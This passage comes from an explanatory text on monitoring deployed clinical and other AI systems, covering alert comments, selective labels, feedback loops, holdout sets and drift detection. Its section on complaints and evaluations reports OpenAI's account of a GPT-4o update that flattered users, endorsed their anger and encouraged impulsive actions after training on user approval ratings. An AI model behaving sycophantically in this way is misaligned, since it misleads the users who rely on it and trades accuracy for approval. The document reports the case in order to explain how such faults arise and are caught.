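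Aaron and colleagues then examined the comments systematically. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of these had at least ten comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments for each of these 120, 4,868 in all, and checked them against patients' records. She classed a rule as broken if at least one alert fired contrary to the rule's stated logic. If the rule worked as written but ignored an important fact in the patient's chart, she classed it as "not broken, but could be improved". A second reviewer checked her conclusions.

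Sixty-two rules were broken and 13 could be improved. Together they made up 62.5% of the rules examined and 27% of all rules that had fired. One broken rule recommended a beta blocker to heart patients who were already taking carvedilol, because the drug database filed carvedilol under "alpha/beta blockers" and the rule did not include that class.

Reading thousands of comments takes time, so the team also tested three ways of deciding which rules to investigate first. Each gave every rule a score between 0 and 1:

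- **Frequency:** the number of comments divided by the number of times the alert fired.
- **Cranky words:** the share of a rule's comments that contained a word, phrase or piece of punctuation from a list of signs of annoyance.
- **Naive Bayes classifier:** the share of a rule's comments that a simple learned model marked as worth investigating.

To train the classifier, a reviewer labelled up to ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not. For a new comment, a naive Bayes classifier calculates a score for each label k:

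score(k) = P(k) · Π P(w|k)

P(k) is the share of training comments with label k, and P(w|k) reflects how common a word or pair of words w is in those comments. The product includes every word and pair in the comment, and the classifier chooses the label with the higher score. The method is called naive because it multiplies the probabilities as though the words occurred independently.

| Ranking method | Faulty rules in top 10 | In top 20 | In top 30 | AUC |
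|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, on average | 6.25 | 12.5 | 18.75 | 0.50 |
| Frequency | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
| Cranky words | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Naive Bayes | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |

"Faulty" includes broken and improvable rules. The AUC measures how well each method ranks them above sound ones. Ranking by frequency did no better than chance, perhaps because some sound alerts attract many routine comments, such as "patient declined". The list of cranky words did almost as well as the classifier and took much less work to prepare.

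The 36,369 comments in the study amount to about 55 a day and average 25 characters, so the maintainers at Partners HealthCare could read them all instead of using either ranking to choose among them. They began to receive a daily email containing every comment from the previous 24 hours, with the cranky ones highlighted.

The team called a rule broken if it had fired wrongly once, even if it had worked thousands of times, so the figure of 62 broken rules doesn't measure how much harm they did. The team also did not investigate the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, some of which were probably broken too. The rankings may look better than they would elsewhere, because the same reviewer labelled the comments and classified the rules, relying on what the comments said for both tasks.

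Comments are especially good at exposing rules that have been wrong since their first day. A chart of daily firings can't reveal these errors because the count never changes abruptly. Comments can't expose an alert that fails to appear, like the missing thyroid alerts at Brigham and Women's, because the comment box appears only with an alert.

Larger hospitals may have too many comments to read. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee collected 85,886 in a year, about 235 a day. For *Why do users override alerts?* (2024), Liu, McCoy and colleagues gave 3,919 comments on eight of the hospital's alerts to the language model GPT-4 and, separately, to two doctors with experience of alert systems. All three summarised the reasons for overriding each alert. Five experts then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

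The experts rated GPT-4's summaries more complete than the doctors' (3.4 against 2.7) and about equally clear and accurate. The usefulness ratings were 4.0 and 3.9, a difference that did not meet the researchers' own threshold for statistical significance, although they call it significant in their abstract. One doctor mistook "ambulatory" in comments on a blood clot alert for the name of a clinic. It meant that the patient was walking around and so needed no preventive treatment. The researchers estimated that summarising a year's comments on 195 alerts would cost $8.17.

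The study did not test whether anyone improved an alert after reading a summary. A good summary of the main reasons may still be a poor way to find faults. If 400 doctors write that the patient declined a vaccine and two write that the patient has already had it, the two are more likely to have found an error in the rule, but a summary could easily omit their comments. Liu and colleagues noticed a related weakness. GPT-4 produced a category called "specific medical circumstances", which is accurate but gives a maintainer nothing to act on, while one doctor specified that an alert was checking the time of a blood test incorrectly. The researchers suggest that a model could also flag individual comments for a person to read, which would work better for finding faults.

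### Stopping the action

A maintainer who reads a complaint may be unable to fix its cause alone. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that asks hospital doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines. The alert fires needlessly if a doctor opens the medicine list before the pharmacist has finished with it. The maintainer could make the alert wait for the pharmacist, but doctors and pharmacists first have to agree on who does what, and when.

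Sometimes a correction changes the system's record but doesn't stop people from acting on the original output. This happened on 20 October 2025 at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera images for guns. It flagged a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of chips.

According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the software issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. Two of the school system's safety managers and an official who worked with the county police reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17, the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. In WMAR's *State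 officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the student said that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him.

The reviewers recognised the error within two minutes, 17 minutes before the police arrived, but their cancellation failed because the original alert had already gone to other people. The Baltimore Banner, citing an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education, reports that 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened the alert in a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came as another text message, which the inspector general thought a person could overlook while zooming in on a phone. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

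The school system says that staff outside the safety office receive alerts only for awareness, and that the principal should have contacted the safety office directly. It responded mainly with training and reminders. Training might well help. The inspector general found no attendance logs to confirm that administrators had received the original training, and recommended holding it twice a year. But even a trained principal who sees what looks like a gun and has missed the cancellation has a strong reason to call the police.

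The inspector general also recommended that staff view alerts in the Omnilert app instead of relying on texts, so that everyone sees the same display, and that the safety office reconsider how many people receive alerts. If the app replaced a cancelled alert with a notice of the cancellation, anyone still studying the image would learn that the reviewers had dismissed it. The schools could also withhold each alert from everyone else until the reviewers had decided. This would delay warnings about real guns by a minute or two, which could matter a great deal. However, fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts the district had sent since 2023 required a call to the police.

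WMAR, citing the same investigation, notes that once the police have been called, the school system no longer controls who receives what information. A cancellation therefore has to reach the police dispatcher as well as the school. In this case, officers answered the call even though an official attached to their own department had taken part in the cancellation.

Repairing the detector is a separate problem, and the published explanations of its mistake differ. An Omnilert spokesperson attributed the mistake to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, while the inspector general attributed it to the position and movement of the student's hand. A maintainer would need to know which was right, because each explanation would require different examples to retrain the software. The student's family believes race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, noting that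 the software does not consider race, but a detector can make more mistakes on one group of people without using race as an input. Only a comparison of false alerts between groups could show whether this detector does.

### When complaints and evaluations disagree

Language model developers can receive complaints from a very large number of users, but these complaints may conflict with the developers' own evaluations. Two companies published accounts of such conflicts in 2025.

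Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three separate faults in the systems that run its language model Claude. Users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025, but at first the company could not distinguish these reports from the normal variation in complaints. The reports persisted, and the company found the faults after opening an investigation in late August. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word fragment.

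The faults overlapped and affected different versions of Claude on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce what users described, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so many complaints reached the company without the input that had caused them. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers made the first fault much worse. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the company did not immediately connect them with the change.

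An evaluation could miss the first fault because it initially affected only 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model answers 90% of test questions correctly in normal conditions and 60% when requests are misrouted. The average score then falls by 0.8% × 30, or 0.24 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.95 points, so nobody would notice. At the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. The score would then fall by 4.8 points, which should be visible if the test questions pass through the same servers as users' requests.

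Users were better placed to notice the fault because the misrouting was uneven. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. A few people therefore had a consistently bad experience while average quality hardly changed. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and said it would continuously run quality evaluations on the systems that serve its users.

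OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy among its release tests. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 because its evaluations looked good and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. It began to withdraw the update three days later, after seeing how the model behaved in wider use.

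The corrections failed at a different step in each company. At Anthropic, complaints arrived, but engineers often lacked the conversations behind them and could not link them to a particular change. At OpenAI, the people who decided on the release knew about the testers' doubts but gave more weight to the numbers. The faults themselves probably explain part of the difference in speed. Sycophancy affected conversations throughout ChatGPT and anyone could recognise it in a screenshot, while Anthropic's faults were intermittent. Both accounts come from the companies responsible, which chose what to disclose.

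OpenAI said it would let testers' impressions block future releases even when the measurements looked good. The policy would have stopped this update, but it will also delay some harmless ones, because a tester can dislike a change of tone that does no damage.

User feedback had also helped cause the problem. The update's training added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and OpenAI believes this weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model trained on their approval can learn to agree when it should object. The ratings reached the maintainers and changed the model, as a correction should, but they recorded whether users liked an answer, not whether it was right.

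## Why recorded outcomes can hide the errors

Maintainers can avoid the weakness of user ratings by recording what later happened in each case. An eye examination shows whether the retina was damaged, whatever anyone thought of the model's grade. But recorded outcomes are not enough on their own to correct the system, because they may arrive too late to help, cover only the cases that the system flagged, or be influenced by the system's output. The records can then look normal while errors increase.

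### Outcomes that arrive late

When the model in the eye clinic misses damage, the clinic may not find out until the patient's next screening a year later. By then, a clinic that screens 40 people a day, 250 days a year, will have used the model on another 10,000 people. Its newest results will measure how well the model worked a year earlier, with the camera and patients the clinic had then.

Results that arrive at different speeds can also mislead. Suppose a hospital's model warns that 100 patients discharged on the same day are likely to return within 30 days. Forty will return, half of them in the first ten days. On day 10, a maintainer who counts only the cases with a known result finds 20 returns and no false alarms, so the warnings look 100% correct. If she counts everyone still at home as a false alarm, the warnings look 20% correct. The true figure is 40%, but she can't know that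 until the 30 days are over.

Infrequent checks add to the delay. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), a position paper, argues that clinicians often check deployed models sporadically, by hand, and look at average performance, so patients may suffer significant harm before anyone detects a decline. An average can hide a recent change. If the error rate doubles from 5% to 10% at the start of December, the average for the year is only 5.4%.

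### Cases that nobody checks

In the eye clinic, specialists examine only the patients with a positive grade, so the clinic has no ground truth for the others. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes data as selectively labelled when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. In its bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases him.

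Suppose the model grades 1,000 patients and flags 100. Specialists examine those 100 and find disease in 60, so the recorded precision, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is 60%. Another 40 diseased patients are among the 900 whom nobody examines. The clinic then starts to serve people with a form of the disease that the model doesn't recognise, and the number of missed cases doubles.

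| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and examined | 100 | 100 |
| Disease found among them | 60 | 60 |
| Recorded precision | 60% | 60% |
| Disease missed among the other 900 | 40 | 80 |
| Share of diseased patients found | 60% | 43% |

The clinic can see only the first three rows, which have not changed. It can tell from its records only that the model missed between 0 and 900 diseased patients, so the model found between 6% and 100% of all diseased patients.

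Analysts can narrow that range by making assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives exact answers under two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded data, the choice of which to check must be unrelated to the true outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of being checked. The first condition fails if a nurse refers a patient because of something she noticed but did not record. The second often fails too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the kinds of cases people find very easy to put in the unchecked group never appear in the labelled data. Reweighting cannot help with these cases because there are no labelled examples of them to reweight, as with images from a scanner absent from the test data.

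Lakkaraju and colleagues offer a partial solution for bail, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. An analyst starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, because the court knows whether they returned. The model selects the riskiest for detention until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. The analyst then compares the failure-to-return rate among the remaining defendants with the rate among those the stricter judge released. The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases, and it provides no information about defendants whom every judge detains. Contraction would also be hard to use in a clinic where one model applies one threshold to everyone, because no lenient decision-maker would have sent the borderline patients for examination.

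### What a random audit adds

A random audit meets both conditions by design, because chance alone decides which unflagged cases a specialist examines. If a share r of unflagged cases are errors and the specialist examines n of them, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − r)^n

In the example, r is 40/900, or about 4.4%. The chance first reaches 95% when n is 66. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is about 3 divided by r, so errors ten times rarer would require about 670 examinations from a continuing stream of patients.

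Finding one error shows that the model misses some patients, but not that it has begun to miss more. Among 66 audited cases, the clinic should expect about three errors before the shift and six after it. If it raised an alarm at six or more errors, it would notice the doubling only 54% of the time and raise a false alarm in 7% of normal audits. To notice a doubling 80% of the time with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have to audit roughly 170 cases, even if it knew the original error rate exactly. If it had to estimate that rate from an earlier audit of the same size, each audit would need nearly 400 cases. Statistical methods that combine a few checked cases with many unchecked predictions can sometimes reduce the number of cases that need checking.

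An audit mainly takes specialists' time. At five minutes a case, 66 cases take five and a half hours and 170 take about fourteen. The number of cases required depends on the error rate and hardly at all on the size of the programme, so a national programme could manage an audit that would burden a single clinic. But a national sample might include only one or two patients from a clinic with a faulty camera. To get the same assurance for each of 100 clinics, the programme would need 6,600 examinations.

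The audit also has to be independent of the system. The experiments with planted errors suggest that a specialist who sees the model's negative grade first may simply agree with it. Using a second model as the judge creates a similar risk. If an automated judge screens a clinical system's output, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends taking random and high-risk samples of both the outputs the judge accepts and those it rejects, because its criteria may miss the harm altogether. The paper also recommends that clinicians review fresh cases. Re-scoring old reference cases can expose a change in the judge, but not a mismatch between the judge and today's patients.

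An audit is possible only where someone can still establish the truth. A specialist can re-examine an eye photograph that the model cleared, but nobody can tell from a file whether a detained defendant would have returned to court, or whether a treated patient would have fallen ill without the treatment.

### When treatment makes a correct warning look false

Suppose a model warns that a patient's kidneys are about to fail. Her doctor stops a drug that was damaging them, and she recovers. Her record now contains a warning and no kidney failure, exactly like the record of a patient for whom the warning was a mistake.

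Let v be the share of warnings that would come true if nobody acted, and t the share of those outcomes that treatment prevents. Then

recorded precision = v · (1 − t)

If 60% of a model's warnings would come true without treatment, and treatment prevents half of those outcomes, the recorded precision is 30%. A hospital whose treatment had no effect would record 60% for the same model. Recorded precision can also stay the same when both the model and the treatment get worse. If only 45% of warnings would come true without treatment, and treatment prevents only one-third of those outcomes, the recorded precision is still 30%.

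Retraining on these records can make matters worse, because the new model learns that a dangerous pattern is often followed by a good outcome. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) showed that a risk score becomes miscalibrated when developers update it on data from a setting where the existing score already guides treatment.

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the effect with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They trained models to predict death or acute kidney injury, then changed some recorded outcomes as if doctors had acted on the predictions. In every test, they set each model's threshold to catch 90% of the patients with a recorded bad outcome.

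In their first scenario, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, in relative terms, after a single retraining on data that its own use had altered. An earlier version, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), reports a case where specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, raising false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. That happened at the lowest level of use, where 5% of correct warnings prevented a death.

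The large loss of specificity, despite so few prevented deaths, may depend heavily on the assumed rate of neglect. The simulation also turned 1% of the model's correct low-risk predictions into deaths, at every level of use, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model had rated them low-risk. If the model has to catch 90% of all deaths, a few deaths among low-risk patients can force the threshold down sharply. This may be why a tenfold increase in successful warnings raised the average loss of specificity only from 20% to 31%.

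In the second scenario, doctors used a kidney-injury model, and developers later trained a new mortality model on the resulting records. Preventing a kidney injury sometimes also prevented a death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 followed a kidney injury, and the simulation removed 18 to 185 of these. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, while its AUC fell by at most 4%. Use of the kidney-injury model could thus worsen the mortality model even if the team had never used a mortality model before, and the team might miss the problem if it checked only AUC.

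In the third, both models ran at the same time. When a doctor acted on one prediction, the patient's condition changed, and the other prediction could become out of date. This reduced each model's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, and the losses were largest when doctors followed the predictions most often.

Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model a record of earlier predictions that doctors had acted on, and they tried removing those patients from the training data. Neither correction fully restored performance. They simulated only models that give yes-or-no answers from tabular data. They also note that this reversal cannot affect a diagnosis of a patient's present condition, because later treatment cannot change what was in the eye when the nurse photographed it.

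### When the system's mistakes become the labels

A wrong prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, describe a case in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. If the doctor believes the prediction and replaces treatment with palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure, the patient may die, and the prediction will then look correct in the record.

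A mistake can become a label without affecting anyone's health. The false summary in London put type 2 diabetes in a healthy man's record. If someone had tested the tool against that record before the nurse questioned it, the false diagnosis would have counted as correct.

Adam and colleagues simulated this loop with 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. In the chronological version, they trained a model on data from 1996 and 1997, updated it each year and tested it on the next year's patients. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated doctor trusted the prediction, they changed the recorded outcome to death. They usually set the model's initial threshold so that it wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors.

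Based on these figures, 100 of every 1,000 new patients die and 900 should survive. The model wrongly predicts death for 180 of those 900. If doctors always trust it, there are 280 recorded deaths, 64% of which result from the model's errors. Every patient the model flagged has a recorded death, so its recorded precision is 100%.

When doctors trusted the model completely, its false-positive rate kept rising as the updates continued. In one experiment the AUC stayed stable during this rise, because the model still ranked patients in nearly the same order even as more of the survivors fell on the wrong side of the threshold. The false-positive rate rose more slowly when doctors trusted the model less. Without feedback, a model that Adam and colleagues updated every year did better than one they never updated, but it did worse when there was feedback.

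The researchers describe this as a worst case, and it is unrealistic in one respect, because a hospital would notice if deaths in intensive care almost tripled. The simulation is more plausible for labels such as diagnosis codes, which a clerk can copy from the system without any visible change in the patient.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) also reports a second set of simulations, which used the hospital records along with data on income and credit risk. These compared neural networks of different sizes, again assuming that every false positive became a label. When the initial false-positive rate was 20%, larger networks deteriorated faster than a simple model because they could fit the false labels more closely. At 10%, size made no clear difference. A threshold with a false-positive rate of 9% also gave better average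 performance after 2002 than one with a rate of 19%, even though the 19% threshold had scored better at the start.

False labels were hard to find afterwards. On the credit data, none of the three methods Adam and colleagues tested identified them better than chance. They also warn that a silent trial, in which a hospital runs a model without showing anyone its predictions, cannot reveal the problem, because unseen predictions cannot alter the records. A model can therefore pass such a trial and still corrupt its own labels once staff start to use it.

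The loop can operate even when nobody acts on a prediction. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) models an image-tagging system whose training data grow in rounds. Each round adds m examples that people have labelled and k that the current model has labelled. Starting from n₀ human labels, the model's share after t rounds is

t·k / (n₀ + t·(m + k))

When a dataset starts with 10,000 labels and gains 1,000 human and 4,000 model labels each round, the model has supplied 57% of the data after five rounds. In the paper's experiments, retraining classifiers on later data raised their accuracy but also increased their bias, so maintainers who tracked only accuracy would have seen the update as an improvement.

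### Withholding the output from some cases

The most direct way to learn what would have happened without the system is to withhold its output in some randomly chosen cases. Patients in this holdout set receive standard care whatever the model predicts, so its predictions cannot alter their outcomes. In the kidney example, about 60% of the withheld warnings would come true, compared with 30% of those that doctors saw. The hospital would learn that the model was more accurate than the records suggested, and that acting on the warnings helped.

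Recent work has looked for versions of this test that are easier to run or can be repeated. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an algorithm that uses T cases for intervention testing and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether predictions are changing outcomes. Because the answer may change over time, maintainers can repeat the test on T out of every Z cases. With T at 200 and Z at 5,000, for example, the test would involve 4% of cases. A "yes" would be a reason not to treat recorded outcomes as a plain measure of accuracy, but the test would not correct the records.

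*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on predictions that affect their own outcomes, notes that holdouts are difficult to run for models that predict death or readmission. It describes alternatives that avoid a holdout by using data the model has already influenced, though they rely more on assumptions. One, called CheckerBoard, is meant to determine whether a change in a stream of data came from the model's own influence or from an outside cause. Another estimates the eventual outcome by treating the model's prediction as an additional input, which works only if the data are sufficient to identify the prediction's causal effect.

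The ethical objection to a holdout is that it denies some patients a warning that might help them. In the kidney example, estimating the precision to within 10 percentage points would require withholding about 92 warnings. About 55 of the patients who went unwarned would develop kidney failure, and the usual response to a warning would have prevented it in about 28 of them.

One reply is that hospitals often adopt a model before anyone has shown that it benefits patients, as with Epic's first sepsis model. If nobody knows whether acting on the warnings helps, patients in the holdout may lose nothing, and some may avoid needless treatment. This is the usual justification for a randomized trial, and it is a good one for a new system, but it no longer applies once a trial has shown that the warnings save lives.

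Another reply is that a small holdout can protect many later patients from a badly updated model. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, show how to choose its size and apply their method to a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The trade-off can be written as

total harm = h·n + g(n)·(N − n)

Suppose n of N people are in the holdout. Each of them has a risk h of illness, and each of the others, for whom the updated score is used, has a risk g(n). A larger holdout gives better data, so g(n) falls as n grows. If N is 10,000, h is 10%, and g(n) is 6% plus 4/n, a holdout of 100 leads to 1,000 illnesses in total and a holdout of 3,000 leads to 729. The best size is 1,000, which leads to 676.

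But the people in the holdout take on extra risk for the benefit of others. At the best holdout size, they have 36 more illnesses than they would have had with the updated score. Even if the total number of illnesses is low, it is still an open question whether the hospital may impose that risk without asking them. Asking for consent could also make the holdout less representative if some kinds of patients tend to refuse.

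A hospital can reduce the harm to holdout patients by introducing the system in a few wards at a time, in random order. Patients in the later wards serve as the holdout and lose nothing they already had. But the comparison ends once every ward has the system, so it cannot detect a shift two years later. The hospital could also withhold only borderline warnings, where the benefit is probably smallest, but it would learn nothing about the clearest cases.

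Adam and colleagues argued in 2020 that clinics would reject randomized decisions, because doctors would lose trust in a model that gave different answers for similar patients. This is a stronger argument against randomly altering predictions than against randomly withholding them. A doctor who knows that the system withholds its prediction for one patient in fifty has less reason to think it inconsistent, though she may still object to the missing predictions.

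Some useful information can be collected without withholding anything from patients. Adam and colleagues (2022) suggest recording a clinician's opinion just before and just after she sees the prediction, to measure how much the model swayed her. They would do this for only a random fraction of patients, to avoid disrupting the clinic's work. The first opinion is free of the model's influence, though it is not ground truth.

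Vaid and colleagues recommend recording how and when predictions influence care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) explains that most proposed remedies depend on this information. A maintainer needs it to tell which apparent false alarms might be cases where treatment prevented the predicted outcome, though she still cannot know what would have happened to any one treated patient without treatment. But for a system with proven benefits, such records and a random audit of unflagged cases are easier to defend than a permanent holdout.

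## Detecting harmful changes with few or no correct answers to compare against

Random audits and recorded outcomes supply only a few correct answers, often late. The inputs and the system's own answers are available immediately and in large numbers. Many monitoring methods therefore use only the inputs and the system's answers to detect signs of harmful changes, or use them to learn more from the few correct answers.

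### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test compares a reference sample, collected while the system worked well, with a sample of live inputs. It estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. A photograph has far too many pixels to compare one by one, so the maintainer first reduces each image to a few numbers, such as its brightness and sharpness. For each number, the widely used Kolmogorov–Smirnov test calculates

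D = largest value of |F(z) − G(z)| over all z

F(z) is the share of reference images with a value of z or less, and G(z) is the same share for live images. Suppose 20% of the reference images and 45% of this week's live images have a certain brightness or less, and the gap is smaller at every other brightness. D is then 25 percentage points. With 100 images in each sample, chance produces a gap of more than about 19 points only 5% of the time, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm. With 20 images in each, the gap would have to reach about 43 points to raise an alarm.

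Testing more features makes it more likely that at least one will show a large gap by chance. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of features. With a 5% threshold and ten features, each feature would need a gap large enough to occur by chance only 0.5% of the time.

Such a test could have exposed the fault in the invented thyroid model, whose live software did not recognise the new code for amiodarone. In the reference data, 5% of patients take the drug. If all patients taking it now have the new code, the feature is zero for everyone. If nothing had changed, the chance of seeing only zeros among 100 patients would be 0.6%. The real code change in Boston took effect gradually as new patients replaced old ones. A test that compared each week with the week before might never have raised an alarm, whereas a test against a fixed sample from 2009 would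 have had a growing difference to detect. But harmless differences from a fixed sample also build up over the years.

Rabanser and colleagues compared ways of reducing images to a few numbers. Their main experiments used handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). They added noise to images and rotated, shifted and enlarged them. They also removed examples of one class and made small alterations designed to fool a classifier (adversarial changes). They varied the strength of many of these changes and applied them to 10%, 50% or all of the images.

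The best method overall took the probabilities that the classifier assigned to the possible classes for each image, then ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each class's probabilities. This is convenient because the software already computes these probabilities. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that the method detected with tests at the 5% level.

| Live images tested | All shifts | Small shifts | Large shifts |
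|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 0% | 32% |
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 54% | 100% |

These results are a useful baseline for later methods. They also show that detecting a small shift takes a lot of data. A clinic that screens 40 people a day would need about 250 working days to screen 10,000 patients, and the method would still miss nearly half of the small shifts.

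### Harmless differences and repeated tests

Many shifts do no harm, so detecting more of them is not always an improvement. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of 100 rotating objects, taking one half of each object's rotation as the reference data and the other half as the live data. The test correctly detected the difference, but the classifier remained just as accurate. The test also detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers had generally treated as a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set, which makes no practical difference to the classifier.

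To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish live images from reference images. They checked the original model's answers on the images that the second classifier most confidently identified as live. If the model does badly on these, the shift may be harmful. This check requires correct answers for only a small fraction of the images, but it doesn't measure the overall error rate, because the most unusual images may also be the hardest.

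Repeated testing produces false alarms. When nothing has changed, a daily test at the 5% level still raises about 18 false alarms a year on average (365 × 5%), and the chance of at least one in the first 30 days is 79%. Staff who investigate these and find nothing may start to ignore the alarm.

A maintainer could divide the 5% by 365, which would keep the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5%. But with 100 photographs in each sample, the brightness gap would have to exceed about 31 points instead of 19. The guarantee would also end after a year, although the clinic would presumably keep using the system.

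### Checking continuously without extra false alarms

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) argues that a warning method should ignore benign shifts and allow continuous monitoring without raising the false-alarm rate. The paper's method tracks the model's errors instead of its inputs, so it needs correct answers for the cases it monitors.

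It relies on a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one moment chosen in advance. If a maintainer calculates a new interval every day, sooner or later one will probably miss. A confidence sequence is a series of wider intervals with a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value, however long the series continues. The maintainer can therefore check it every day and stop at any time. The alarm rule is

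raise an alarm when L(t) > U + ε

U is an upper limit for the model's error rate under reference conditions, L(t) is the lower limit of a confidence sequence for its average error rate since deployment, and ε is the increase the hospital will tolerate. If U has a 5% chance of being too low and L(t) has a 5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of a false alarm over the system's life is at most 10%.

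Suppose the model made errors on 5% of 1,000 reference cases. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin of

√(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)) ≈ 3.9 percentage points

which makes U 8.9%. If the hospital tolerates an increase of 5 points, the alarm sounds only when L(t) passes 13.9%. With 10,000 reference cases the margin would be 1.2 points, and the alarm would sound at 11.2%.

Averaging a model's errors since deployment can greatly delay the alarm. If the error rate is 5% for 200 days and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another 100 days to reach 10%, even if the hospital knows every correct answer. Restarting the average every few months would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Other sequential methods test for a recent change. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes one whose expected delay depends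 inversely on the increase in the model's average loss, so it detects a severe fault sooner than a mild one.

### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal accuracy on their own

Correct answers are expensive, so it's tempting to estimate accuracy from the inputs and the model's answers alone. Without further assumptions, this is impossible. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 eyes, and 100 of them have borderline signs that the model grades as healthy. Of the other 900 grades, 850 are correct. Now consider two possible worlds:

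- In world A, the borderline eyes are healthy, and the model's accuracy is 95%.
- In world B, the borderline eyes are diseased, and the model's accuracy is 85%.

The photographs, grades and confidence scores are identical in both worlds. Any method that uses only these must give the same estimate in both, so it will be wrong by at least 5 points in one of them. Similarly, an alarm based on the same data that sounds 5% of the time in world A will also sound only 5% of the time in world B, where it should sound.

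Unlabelled data can show how common each kind of input is, but not how often the model's answer to it is correct. Collecting more unlabelled data would not help, because the same inputs would be consistent with the model being right or wrong. Any method for estimating accuracy without correct answers must therefore assume something about how inputs and correct answers are linked, and its estimate is only as reliable as that assumption.

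### Disagreement between models

When two models disagree on a case, at least one of them is wrong. So if the correct answer to each input has not changed, more disagreement between models, such as D'Amour and colleagues' copies of one classifier, suggests that the live cases have become harder for the model.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this idea in a method called D3M. It works as follows:

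1. Developers train the model with a final layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each input. The model's ordinary answer comes from averaging over this range.
2. From data that they kept out of training, they draw a batch of m inputs. They sample from the range of scores to create many alternative sets of answers to the batch, and calculate how far each set k differs from the ordinary answers:

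   d(k) = (number of inputs on which set k differs from the ordinary answer) / m

They record the largest d(k), then repeat the process with new batches to learn how much disagreement is normal.
3. After release, the software does the same with each batch of live inputs. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it raises an alarm if the largest disagreement is in the top 10% of the recorded values.

For example, if the largest disagreement was below 12% in nine out of ten practice batches, a live batch where it reached 20% would trigger an alarm. The monitor doesn't need correct answers or the original training data, so a hospital can use it even where privacy rules prevent it from keeping those records.

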